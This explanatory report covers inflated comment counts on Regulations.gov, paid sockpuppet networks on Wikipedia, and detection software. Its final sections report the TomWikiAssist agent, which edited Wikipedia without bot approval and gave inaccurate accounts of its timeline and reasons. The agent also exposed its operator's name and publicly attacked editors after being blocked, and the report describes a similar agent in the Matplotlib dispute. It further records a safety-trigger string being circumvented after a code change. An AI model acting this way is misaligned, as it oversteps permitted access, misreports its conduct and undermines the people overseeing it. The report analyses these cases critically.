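Filing 12,000 letters required a list of names, but until September 2026 a person could raise a docket's comment count on Regulations.gov without any. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain how in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. The comment form asked people who attached a file whether they were submitting it for several people or organisations. Anyone who ticked "yes" had to enter the number represented, from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public total of comments received.

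The question let a union that had collected 5,000 signatures submit them as one document and have the total reflect 5,000 people. But the site accepted whatever figure the commenter typed. In July 2026 Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket that showed 310 comments, and by the next day the total exceeded a million. A single entry of the maximum, 999,999, would have been enough to raise it to 1,000,309. Inflating the total this way was free, whereas Broadband for America had paid nearly 50 cents for each fake comment in 2017.

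Such an entry misleads readers about whose views a contribution represents, though its author may use a real name and write without AI. It adds no text, so staff who read the comments would not notice it. It would mislead only people who rely on the total, as journalists do. They reported 500,000 comments on a proposal by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to change the rules for federal grants, including those for scientific research. The site showed 496,606 comments received, but the office had posted only 164,654.

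The lower figure, which Marcum and Haddad call the true count, is better treated as a minimum, because agencies may hold comments back for review or choose not to post them. The difference of 331,952 does not prove deceit. An organisation that truthfully reported the signatures on a petition would have caused the same kind of gap as a prankster, and the form required no evidence from either. The figures do show that nobody could tell from the total how many people had commented.

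To see whether others had used the form in this way, Marcum and Haddad drew a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. The two numbers were close for most of the rules but far apart for a few.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management test | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | mostly the researchers' own test |
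| Safety order for one Airbus Canada aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | unknown |
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | unknown, probably entries on the form |
| EPA water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | one posted letter stands for each mass campaign |
| Copyright Office rule on paying royalties online | 91,510 | 0 | unknown |

The aircraft order's count of 656,575 comments is the strangest, because maintenance instructions of this type usually attract a handful. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that someone inflated the figure, but they could think of no other cause. The comment periods for the aircraft order and the royalties rule both closed in 2025, months before the researchers published their test, so the publication cannot have prompted any inflation. The EPA's docket shows why a gap between the comment count and the comments posted is weak evidence on its own. The agency posted 47 representative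 letters, each standing for a campaign that may have sent thousands of copies, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

The IRS's digital asset docket has a similar gap that nobody has fully explained. Regulations.gov lists 44,821 comments on the proposal and 125,070 on the whole docket. GAO suggests that the larger number may include attachments. But the clean hydrogen docket, which GAO counted the same way, shows 29,989 and 30,067, a difference of 78. If attachments explained both gaps, crypto commenters would have attached nearly two files each on average, and hydrogen commenters almost none. An entry on the form could also be the cause, if the form worked the same way in 2023. The 44,821 figure is safer to quote.

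The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad dated the removal using Internet Archive copies of the site's code. The question was in a copy saved at 12:15 p.m. but not in one saved at 3:14 p.m. On 10 September the agency also changed the description of the total to specify that it includes unpublished comments. The researchers do not know whether their July post, or press coverage of it, prompted the change.

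They noticed the repair by accident while both were working on a website about a Census Bureau proposal on whom to count as residents in 2030. The subject was contentious enough that they expected someone to inflate the total, but the difference between comments received and comments posted stayed fairly steady. The agency did not correct the old totals. In October, the land management docket still showed more than a million comments and the grants rule still showed 496,606, so anyone who looks up the record of that dispute will find the inflated number first.

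### Why a rising total is not evidence of AI or fraud

Even the comments that agencies publish have multiplied. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, analysed 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets. The form's loophole did not affect their figures because they counted published comments.

| Period | Published comments per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
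| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | about 1.52 million |

The dates do not support attributing the last row to AI. The first increase, about sixfold, ended before any language model could write a passable letter. The second was proportionally slightly smaller, and seven of the ten years in that period came before ChatGPT made such a model publicly available at the end of 2022. AI may have contributed since then, but a ten-year average cannot show whether it did.

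Part of the early growth reflects changes in record-keeping. Regulations.gov opened in 2003, and agencies moved their dockets to it gradually, uploading and dating their older files in different ways. Marcum and Paine advise caution about data from before 2007. The series also omits comments to the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which run their own comment systems. The 1.52 million therefore excludes the net neutrality comments of 2017, the largest known fraud in the history of rulemaking.

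Marcum and Paine found that most of the increase came from a few heavily mobilised proposals that drew enormous responses, and that such proposals have become more common. The increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. An average hides this concentration. If 2,000 dockets receive 20 comments each in a year and one more receives 200,000, the annual total rises from 40,000 to 240,000, although nothing has changed for the other 2,000.

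People have ordinary reasons to respond in such numbers. Earlier versions of the grants and census rules had drawn little notice. The 2026 grants proposal, however, would have given political appointees more say over research grants, and the census proposal would have excluded undocumented immigrants from the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states. Advocacy groups organised against both, and a group can bring in thousands of sincere comments in a day by emailing its members a link.

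Fraud and AI use can also occur without a jump in the number of comments. The 12,000 suspect letters to the Labor Department made up only a quarter of a docket that opponents had already made large. Someone who would have written to the IRS anyway still adds only one comment if a chatbot words it.

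## Paid sockpuppet networks on Wikipedia

A firm that wants to improve a client's Wikipedia article may need only two or three accounts, compared with the 12,000 letters it took to make the Labor Department's retirement rule look popular. This is because an edit stands until another editor objects, and few people watch the article on a mid-sized company. Wikipedia's policy gives each person one account, but the software does not enforce it, according to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013), so volunteers have to work out when several accounts have the same operator.

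### How a sockpuppet investigation runs

Any editor who suspects that one person is running several accounts can open a case on a public page. According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, the report must include evidence, normally "diffs", which are links showing what an edit changed. Volunteers do not pursue vague accusations. The accuser need not notify the accused, and usually should not. A clerk (an experienced volunteer who manages the cases) or an administrator then compares how the accounts behave.

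Suppose three accounts have all edited the articles on a dental implant maker, a budget hotel chain and an obscure venture capitalist. All three use the same odd abbreviation in their edit summaries, the short notes that describe each change. When somebody restores a critical paragraph that one of them removed, another removes it again within the hour. Any one of these details could be a coincidence, but all three are unlikely to be. Wikipedia's guide to dealing with sockpuppets ranks this kind of behavioural analysis as the most important tool. But three employees of one agency, each with their own account, might leave much the same pattern as one person with three accounts.

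If doubt remains, an editor can ask for a check by a checkuser, a trusted volunteer who can see technical data hidden from other editors, chiefly which IP addresses an account has used and which other accounts have used them. Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases* gives two common reasons. The behaviour may be suspicious but not clear enough to justify a block, or the operator may have "sleepers", spare accounts that nobody has noticed yet. A clerk reviews the request, and the checkuser then decides independently whether a check is justified. Checkusers do not act on technical suspicion alone, so the accuser needs behavioural evidence first.

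The checkuser reports a grade instead of the data: confirmed, likely, possible, unlikely, unrelated or inconclusive. Checkusers almost never publicly link a named account to an IP address, so everyone else has to trust the grade. Accounts that share an address may belong to different people, since a family, an office or a university may use one connection. Finding no link is even weaker evidence, because an operator can use a different network for each account. According to the guide, the tool is "not magic pixie dust", and volunteers may still block accounts based on their behaviour after a check finds no connection. Checkusers also refuse to run checks for people who want to prove their innocence.

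Behaviour and IP addresses can connect accounts to each other, and the choice of articles may suggest a client. This evidence cannot show who paid for an edit, because a company's fan and its contractor can make the same edit.

Once a checkuser, clerk or uninvolved administrator has reached a decision, an administrator blocks the accounts, and volunteers review what they wrote. On 11 December 2025 the investigations page listed about 80 unresolved cases, the oldest dating from August. In 35 of them a checkuser had finished the technical work, but nobody had closed the case. *How to file a good SPI*, a guide by the experienced investigator Blablubbs, says that cases may wait for days or weeks, whereas volunteers deal with reports of plain vandalism within minutes. The delay helps paid editors, whose polite changes stay in the article while the case waits.

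### Temporary accounts

Until November 2025, anyone could see the IP address of a person who edited the English Wikipedia without logging in. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, announced that the site would stop showing these addresses on 4 November. Logged-out editors now get a temporary account with a label such as ~2025-11111-11, which a cookie ties to their browser. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, the account lasts at most 90 days. Editors who clear their cookies or switch browsers get a new one, but each IP address is limited to six new accounts in 24 hours, created at least ten minutes apart.

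Administrators and other approved editors can still look up the addresses for 90 days after each edit. They may say publicly that two temporary accounts share an address if they reasonably believe it necessary, but generally may not publish the address. Checkusers usually won't publicly link a registered account to a temporary one, because that would reveal the registered user's address to hundreds of people. A December 2025 revision of Wikipedia's privacy rules limits the use of these addresses to investigating and preventing abuse (Sifaoui, 2025, *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*).

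Less of the evidence in a case is now public, and a reporter can no longer see for herself that a logged-out edit came from a company's own network. This probably has little effect on commercial networks, which work mainly through registered accounts that look established. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, compared the 30 days before and after the change on four large sites, including the English Wikipedia. It found no significant change in the number of edits, registrations or blocks, though a smaller share of blocks targeted IP addresses (*Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*). But blocks reflect only the abuse that volunteers find, so the total could have stayed level even if the change had let more sockpuppets escape detection.

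### Wiki-PR

Wiki-PR, a Texas firm that Jordan French and Darius Fisher founded in 2010, openly sold a service writing Wikipedia articles but did the writing covertly. Its website advertised a "network of established Wikipedia editors and admins" and claimed more than 12,000 customers. The Signpost's *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013) put the number of articles that the firm had created, edited or maintained at several thousand. The travel company Priceline confirmed that it had been a client. Most of the articles were about small companies, many of them in Silicon Valley, according to the extract in InfoDocket's *Wikipedia extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013).

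Volunteers began investigating in 2012, starting from an account called Morning277. Many of the suspicious articles cited the same few websites, which accepted articles from anyone. Someone had apparently planted stories there to make a little-known company seem to have press coverage, and the volunteers could find more of the firm's work by looking for other articles that cited those sites. By September 2013 their discussion had more than 900 edits by over 50 people. They had listed 323 confirmed and 84 suspected sockpuppets, according to the Daily Dot article quoted in Macdrifter's *The Battle to Destroy Wikipedia's Largest Sock Puppet Army* (2013).

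The volunteers had found a network of sockpuppet accounts but could not prove who had hired it until customers talked to the press. Four spoke anonymously to Simon Owens of the Daily Dot, and two more spoke to the magazine *Vice*. In October 2013 the community banned Wiki-PR and everyone who worked for it, and in November the Foundation's lawyers sent the company a cease-and-desist letter.

French denied that the accounts were sockpuppets. He told The Washington Times (2013) that the people behind them were all real, that many also edited as volunteers, and that the investigators had wrongly attributed "volumes" of other pages to his firm. "We do paid editing and not paid advocacy," he said. He conceded some "bad calls" about which clients were notable enough for an article.

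Part of this denial may be true. Reporters at the International Business Times concluded that Wiki-PR might not have run Morning277, one of the most prolific accounts in the case. Press reports put the number of blocked accounts at more than 250, lower than the volunteers' total, and neither figure is a reliable count of Wiki-PR's accounts. Even if the accounts belonged to separate people, the firm was still hiding who paid them. Readers of a talk page would have mistaken its contractors for independent editors, and a check of IP addresses would have found nothing to connect them.

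Former employees later told the *Wall Street Journal* that Status Labs, another firm run by Wiki-PR's founders, kept editing clients' articles after the ban.

### Orangemoody

In 2015 Wikipedia volunteers uncovered a sockpuppet network that exploited its own clients. The site's reviewers reject many draft articles about businesses and minor celebrities as promotional or poorly sourced. The operators looked for these drafts, and for deleted articles, and offered to get them published for a fee. Some posed as administrators, and some asked for further payments to protect the article from deletion. According to The Signpost (2015), the targets included a holiday villa company, the jewellery designer Rachel Entwistle and a contestant on a television talent show.

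Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, thought this recruiting set the network apart. In an interview for Williams (2015), *Wikipedia Editors Uncover Extortion Scam*, he said that as far as he knew, clients had approached Wiki-PR themselves. The extortion was new, but the difference in recruiting may be smaller than he suggested, because other reporting says Wiki-PR sent marketing emails aggressively.

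The investigation began in early July and was named after Orangemoody, the first account that volunteers identified. By the end of August, administrators had blocked 381 accounts and deleted more than 200 articles. The reports do not identify a single mistake that exposed the operators, but their business model left evidence. One account would publish an article on a subject that Wikipedia had recently rejected from another account, and every business owner who received an offer was a potential witness.

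How long the network ran is uncertain. According to Slate (2015), checkusers found evidence of activity from April to August, but the investigators suspected that it had started earlier. April may be only as far back as the records went, because Wikimedia deletes editors' IP addresses after a time. If the limit was 90 days then, as it is for temporary accounts now, a check in early July could have reached back only to early April.

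No firm or person publicly answered for Orangemoody the way French had for Wiki-PR. William Beutler, a consultant who advises companies on Wikipedia, doubted that the Foundation would help bring criminal charges. In ThinkProgress' *Wikipedia editors uncover extortion scam and extensive cybercrime syndicate*, he called cooperation with the police "a double-edged sword", since it would help prosecute organised crime but might expose editors' identities. Volunteers discussed limiting accounts per IP address and tightening the criteria for articles on businesses. A limit per address would have hindered careless operators, but also schools and libraries whose users share a connection.

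### The Portland edits

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), a non-profit newsroom in London, reported that Portland, a London public relations firm, had outsourced edits to Wikipedia articles related to some of its clients. The Bureau said it had evidence of such edits from 2016 to 2024. According to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, Web3 Consulting, the business of a contractor Portland allegedly used, made many of these edits between 2016 and 2021.

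The best-known client was the state of Qatar. Some edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen, according to the Bureau, and others concerned Qatar's government before the country hosted the 2022 football World Cup. *Is time running out for Wikipedia?* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Beutler Ink, dates the practice to the early 2010s and also mentions edits about Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya and about the association of the beer Stella Artois with domestic violence. Beutler Ink sells Wikipedia help that follows the site's rules, so it competes with firms that break them.

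Wiki-PR and Orangemoody had added whole articles, which reviewers could inspect, but the Portland contractor reportedly made small changes to existing ones. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto, said in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that such edits make a story credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". An editor who moves a paragraph about terrorist financing lower down, shortens it and adds a sentence about a charity can describe each step as tidying up, whereas deleting the paragraph would invite an argument.

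The known evidence against Portland came mainly from people, not from a mistake on the site. The Bureau's reporters spent months persuading public relations staff to talk, although such staff usually sign strict non-disclosure agreements and risk their jobs by speaking. According to the Bureau, Portland had previously been caught editing Wikipedia and hired a middleman to hide its involvement. If so, the firm responded to being caught by adding an intermediary, much as each subcontractor in the net neutrality campaign put the broadband companies further from the fraud.

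Neither Portland nor Qatar replied to the Bureau's questions. There is no suggestion that Portland's founder, Tim Allan, ordered the edits or knew of them. He had sold most of his shares in the firm.

### The paid-editing rule

Wiki-PR's ban exposed a gap in Wikipedia's rules. The site had guidelines on conflicts of interest, but its terms of use did not clearly require paid editors to disclose that they were paid. In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation changed the terms to require anyone paid to edit to disclose their employer, client and affiliation, which they can do on their user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary. A freelancer whom an agency hires to edit an article about a bank would have to name both the agency and the bank, not just herself or her own consultancy.

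Several large public relations firms promised in 2014 to follow Wikipedia's rules, but undisclosed paid editing continued. Examples include Orangemoody, a year later, and edits attributed to Portland, for which the Bureau's evidence runs to 2024. *Paid editing with political connections* (Smallbones, 2020) describes another firm, which used twelve sockpuppets. The firm had worked for a charity involved in an ethics investigation of the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and on articles about Russian and Ukrainian oligarchs. Smallbones thought volunteers would probably never have identified it without two small editing mistakes. In January 2026, after a tip from the Bureau, volunteers banned two accounts for undisclosed conflict-of-interest editing that had played down the British politician Peter Mandelson's links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

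These cases show that people can break the rule for years, but not how often they do. Editors who comply get no press coverage, and firms that hide their work well may never be counted. The rule's clearest benefit is that administrators can block an undisclosed paid editor without first showing that the edits were biased. It also gives honest consultants a recognised way of working.

The weakness of Wikipedia's disclosure rule is that clients with the most to hide lose the most by following it. The conflict-of-interest guideline asks paid editors to propose changes on the talk page, where an unpaid volunteer decides. Suppose a client would pay £10,000 to have an embarrassing but accurate paragraph removed, and a volunteer would agree to this one time in ten. Proposing the change openly is then worth £1,000 on average. If a hidden edit survives six times in ten, it is worth £6,000 on average,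 minus the cost of being caught the other four times. Hiding is the better choice unless being caught costs the client more than £12,500 each time. Replacing a blocked account costs almost nothing, so only publicity is likely to cost the client that much.

A client with a legitimate complaint, such as an article that gives the wrong founding date, has no reason to take the risk of hiding paid edits, because a volunteer will nearly always agree to the correction. The disclosure rule therefore works well for corrections and badly for whitewashing. Making disclosure more burdensome would lead more of the borderline clients to hide their involvement, whereas answering disclosed requests quickly would lead some of them to disclose it.

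Stricter identity checks would also have drawbacks, because some people have good reasons to run a second account. Jacob Rogers, a Wikimedia lawyer, said that some non-English projects let editors create a second account for controversial subjects and register it with administrators, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia prepares for increase in threats to US editors from Musk*.

### Software that looks for sockpuppets

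Researchers have tried for more than a decade to automate part of this work. The 2013 corpus was meant to train software that could find sockpuppets without relying on IP addresses or an experienced administrator. The Foundation's staff told The Signpost (2020) that they were also working on a tool to find undetected sockpuppets.

Such software can use how people write, such as their word choice, punctuation and sentence structure, or how they behave, such as the number of edits they make and the time between them. Writing is hard to use because each account leaves so little of it. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) draws on edit summaries and article titles from 23,610 past investigations. About a quarter of the edits had no summary, and sockpuppets made nearly two-thirds of those.

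Raszewski and De Kock used meta-learning to train a model that adapts quickly to each new sockpuppet operator, whereas earlier systems learned what sockpuppets in general look like. For each group of accounts, they gave the model edits by the most active account and edits that ordinary users had made to the same articles in the same period. The model then had to identify edits by the group's other accounts. This task resembles a real investigation, which begins with one suspect.

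In 1,355 test cases, about 69 percent of the edits the program flagged came from sockpuppets, and it caught about 71 percent of the sockpuppets' edits. The older approach of training on all the cases together caught 75 percent, but only 51 percent of its flags were right. Two earlier systems scored 73 and 82 on a combined measure of both kinds of error, against 67 for this program. Their task was easier because their training data could include several accounts from the group they were trying to detect.

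Those results come from tests in which sockpuppets made about a third of the edits. The figures imply that the program wrongly flagged roughly one in six edits by innocent users. If it scanned 10,000 edits, 100 of them by sockpuppets, it would catch about 71 of the 100 but also flag more than 1,600 innocent edits, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be right. Many edits by one account would give better evidence than a single edit, but the program would repeatedly flag an innocent editor whose style resembles the operator's.

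Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the program cannot replace human investigators, though it could provide extra evidence or suggest accounts to examine. It did worst on groups that left their summaries blank or wrote conventional ones, such as the name of the section they had edited, because many innocent people do the same. It also learned only from accounts volunteers had already caught, which would not include those of an operator who had avoided the usual mistakes.

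### What changes if AI does the writing

Wiki-PR and Orangemoody operated before language models could write a usable article, and the Portland reporting describes a human contractor. Raszewski and De Kock expect future operators to use language models to disguise their style or automate their edits, but have not tested their program against either tactic. A model could write short, abrupt edit summaries for one account and long, apologetic ones for another, and maintain both styles for years.

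| Signal | Effect of having a language model write the edits |
|---|---|
| Wording, punctuation and edit summaries | Weakens most, since each account can have its own style |
| Accounts that are never active at the same moment | Weakens if software runs the accounts in parallel |
| Shared IP addresses | No direct effect, though careful operators already avoid them |
| Planted articles cited as sources | Weakens as unique fake websites become cheap |
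| Several accounts that serve the same clients | Remains, unless each account has only one client |
| Edits that follow a client's contract or bad publicity | Mostly remains, though an operator can add delays |
| Payments, contracts and people who know about them | Remains |

Even if investigators recognised that a model wrote the text, they would still have to show that the accounts had a common operator, because thousands of unrelated editors may use the same model.

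Shared interests are harder to disguise, because the operator eventually has to edit the client's article. Wiki-PR could have hidden its customer list by giving each customer a separate account, but it would have had to pay someone to make months of harmless edits from each account so that it looked established. A language model could fix grammar in articles about beetles and railway stations for a hundred accounts at once, and each account could then make one paid edit. A volunteer checking any one account would find a long, varied history and a single favourable change to an article about, for example, a hotel chain.

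Evidence of payment would still exist, but volunteers have no power to obtain it. They cannot demand an invoice or release a consultant from a non-disclosure agreement. In the Wiki-PR and Portland cases, customers and industry insiders revealed the connection to a paying firm by speaking to reporters. An operator who replaces contractors with software has fewer people who could do so.

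## An AI agent on Wikipedia and the ban on model-written articles

In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia without a person writing or checking the text. It was an AI agent, a program in which a language model decides on and carries out a series of actions, such as finding sources, writing an article and publishing it. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-based financial modelling software, ran the agent. No published account suggests that anyone paid for its edits, and their subjects had no obvious connection to Covexent's business.

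### What the account disclosed

*TomWikiAssist*, an article in the Wikipedia newsletter *The Wikipedian*, gives the fullest account. Jacobs's agent combined Claude, Anthropic's language model, with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and the Wikipedia articles it created included "Constitutional AI", about a way of training models using written principles, and "Long Bets", about a site for wagers on the distant future. *TomWikiAssist* describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

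Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. When an editor questioned the account, the agent replied that it was an AI. It then added a notice beginning "This account is operated by an AI agent" to its user page, where editors introduce themselves. Until then, the only hint had been the word "Assist" in the account's name, TomWikiAssist, so it was an undisclosed AI participant for its first few days.

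The notice also promised that the account would take responsibility for checking its sources. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent claimed to check citations against scholarly databases such as Crossref, a registry of publications. Such a check can confirm that a paper exists, but not that the paper supports the sentence citing it.

### The bot-approval rule

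Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval for each automated task before starting it. The operator files a public request, and a group of technically skilled volunteers usually allows a short, monitored trial before deciding. The operator must be identifiable on the bot's user page, answer other editors' questions and repair any damage the bot causes. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot at once.

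TomWikiAssist would almost certainly have failed this process. Under the policy, unsupervised bots may not make changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections. A program might, for instance, "correct" an old spelling inside a quotation. Volunteers who don't let bots fix spelling without supervision are unlikely to let one write articles that way.

In its replies, the agent described skipping approval as a plausible reading of the rules, but Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that it later cited the slow process. Neither statement is good evidence of what caused the behaviour, because a model can produce a convincing explanation without any record of its reasons. The agent also wrote that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but *The Wikipedian* dates its first edits to the same week.

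At the time, Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models* already discouraged what the agent was doing. It told editors not to use a model to create new articles "from scratch". But Lebleu blocked the account under the bot policy, two weeks before editors adopted the broader ban of 20 March. Some later news stories mention the block and the ban together in a way that makes the block look like a result of the ban.

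### How much Jacobs directed

In a blog post published on 12 March, *The Interrogation* (2026), the agent wrote that Jacobs had set a general direction but that it had chosen the articles itself, and that he had not reviewed the edits before they went live. Jacobs's account differs slightly. According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which summarises his interview with 404 Media, he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting and stopped following it closely after the first few. He had worried that it would make mistakes, and thought some of its articles strange.

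Jacobs decided that the agent should edit Wikipedia and let it continue unsupervised, while the model chose the subjects and the words. Under the bot policy, Jacobs is responsible for all of the agent's edits. The agent's promise to "take responsibility" had no practical meaning, since nobody can require a program to repair articles.

Editors had trouble finding out who was responsible for the agent. When Lebleu returned to ask what the account was for, the agent's answer included Jacobs's full name. Wikipedia forbids revealing an editor's identity without consent, and nobody had planned for a program that might name its operator or make up a name. Jacobs later confirmed the name by giving interviews. He could have avoided the problem by linking the agent to a pseudonymous account of his own, which is all the bot policy requires to identify an operator.

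One editor tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude. According to *The Wikipedian*, the agent stopped responding the first time, but a second attempt several days later had no effect. The editor then checked the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that Jacobs had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent also described the string and ways around it in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This defence can work against an unprepared operator, but a firm hiding its agents would probably prepare for it.

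The agent responded to the second attempt with a complaint on its talk page, accusing the editor of harassment and of using a slur, "clanker". Because it was blocked, it asked someone else to file the complaint formally. Administrators then stopped the account from posting even on its own talk page. *The Interrogation* called the original block "fair" but objected that editors had asked about the agent's operator instead of its edits.

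Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. These posts, which many news stories presented as a machine's protest, are therefore weak evidence of what an agent does unprompted when people refuse its work.

### The Matplotlib dispute

A month earlier, an agent had reacted similarly to a refusal from an open-source software project. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library that Scott Shambaugh helps maintain as a volunteer. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised Shambaugh's description of the dispute, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the GitHub account was running on OpenClaw, like TomWikiAssist.

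Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice. He answered politely on the proposal's page that the project's norms had developed when everyone in it was human, and that the maintainers kept some easy tasks for newcomers. According to Malwarebytes, the agent later apologised.

Here, too, the published complaint shows that software wrote it, but not how far a person encouraged it. The cases differ mainly in when review happens. A maintainer must accept a change to Matplotlib before it enters the library, so an unwanted proposal takes up a volunteer's time but does not reach users. On Wikipedia, most edits appear immediately, and readers may see a bad one before any volunteer does. Maintainers can also run proposed code to test whether it makes the library faster, whereas checking an encyclopedia article means reading its sources.

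### The ban of 20 March 2026

Editors had been discussing how to protect Wikipedia from AI agents since mid-February, but the larger problem was people pasting in chatbot text. The Signpost reported in October 2025 that edits by accounts blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days. At that rate they would grow more than twelvefold in a year, though stricter enforcement could account for part of the rise. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that reports about AI use were overwhelming editors.

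On 20 March editors adopted a new version of the guideline by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed it. The new version forbids editors to use language models "to generate or rewrite article content" in new or existing articles. It is formally a guideline, though many reports call it a policy, so editors should generally follow it but exceptions are allowed. It covers only the English Wikipedia. The German-language edition had already adopted a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

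The guideline names two exceptions, both for AI-assisted contributions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after reviewing each one, provided the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know the original language well enough to check the translation.

Suppose an editor has written about a railway museum from local histories. She may ask a chatbot to fix her grammar, but not to turn her notes into paragraphs. She also may not accept a "smoother" version that adds a claim her sources don't support, such as that the museum is popular. Editors soon narrowed the copyediting exception. A copy of the guideline from 22 March allowed "refinements", but by 27 March the text quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits".

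### How editors recognise model-written text

Wikipedia's software doesn't stop anyone from pasting in a chatbot's paragraph, so volunteers have to find it afterwards. Editors look for signs such as bold type or bulleted lists in odd places, and WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, maintains a guide to the signs. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a rule that lets an administrator quickly delete an AI-generated article that meets certain criteria.

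These signs help volunteers decide what to check, but they don't prove much about the writer. Some people write like chatbots, and Wikipedia's guideline on large language models requires more evidence than style before anyone imposes sanctions. It advises editors to check whether the text follows Wikipedia's content rules and to look at the person's other recent edits. Citations are more useful than style, because someone who cites a book that does not exist cannot have read it. Editors have to remove the sentence whether a model or a person invented the title.

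The bot rule is harder to enforce by inspecting a finished article, because the article does not show whether a person submitted it. Editors traditionally recognised unapproved bots by their speed and volume, but an agent can edit at a human pace. TomWikiAssist did, and its own answer settled whether it was a bot.

### Wiki Education's review

The best evidence about the quality of model-written articles comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and others to edit and brings in about 19 percent of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organisation's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran all 3,078 new articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 percent. None of these predated the launch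 of ChatGPT, and the flagged share rose from term to term.

About half the staff then spent a month checking the 178 articles against their sources. Only 7 percent of the articles, about a dozen, contained the invented sources the staff had expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited a real and relevant source for a statement it does not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

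Citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is worse than citing a fake one because it is harder to detect. For example, an article might say that a town's bridge reopened in 1954 after a flood and cite a history of the county. An editor who looks up the book will find that it exists and has a chapter on bridges, but only someone who reads the chapter will learn that it mentions neither the flood nor the date. The statement may be true, but nobody can tell from the citation.

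The staff did not do the same for the 2,900 articles that Pangram had passed, so the review cannot show how much more often the flagged articles failed than ordinary student work does. The flagged articles may also have been worse than other chatbot-assisted ones, since participants who rewrote a chatbot's draft and checked each source were probably less likely to be flagged. Still, a student who had read the sources would be unlikely to get nearly every sentence wrong. The review also covered only models from 2022 to 2025, and Wiki Education cautions that its findings may not hold throughout 2026. Newer agents can open a source and compare it with the sentence that cites it, though nobody has published a similar review of their articles.

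In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked participants' edits almost immediately. Anyone whose text Pangram flagged got an automatic email, and staff reverted flagged text in live articles. Based on the earlier trend, the organisation had expected about 25 percent of participants to add AI-written text to articles, but only 5 percent did. The 25 percent is a projection rather than a result from a comparison group, and Pangram would have missed anyone who learned to evade it. Still, the fivefold difference suggests that many participants had not known that pasting from a chatbot was a problem.

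The checks also showed that the copyediting exception is hard to apply. Many participants whose text Pangram flagged said they had only used Grammarly, a writing tool, to correct their English. Wiki Education found that Grammarly's small corrections never triggered the detector, but its more advanced features did. A participant may honestly describe both as copyediting, although only the small corrections clearly fit the guideline.

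### Whether the ban punishes honesty

The main argument for the ban is the work of cleaning up model-written articles. A chatbot can write an article in a minute, and Wiki Education's staff spent far longer cleaning up the flagged articles than the participants had probably spent creating them. Volunteers who had to disprove each sentence before removing it would never catch up. Agents make the imbalance worse because they can edit around the clock, as Lebleu told Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. A short rule also tells newcomers what not to do. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the rule as simple and clear, while the veteran editor David Lovett thought it was not strict enough.

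The objection is that the account that admitted being an AI lost its access, so the next operator will learn not to disclose theirs. According to ForkLog, Lebleu similarly said that editors had been lucky this bot was open about being an AI, since other agents have good reason to hide it. Jacobs called the block an overreaction and predicted that editors would have to get used to agents.

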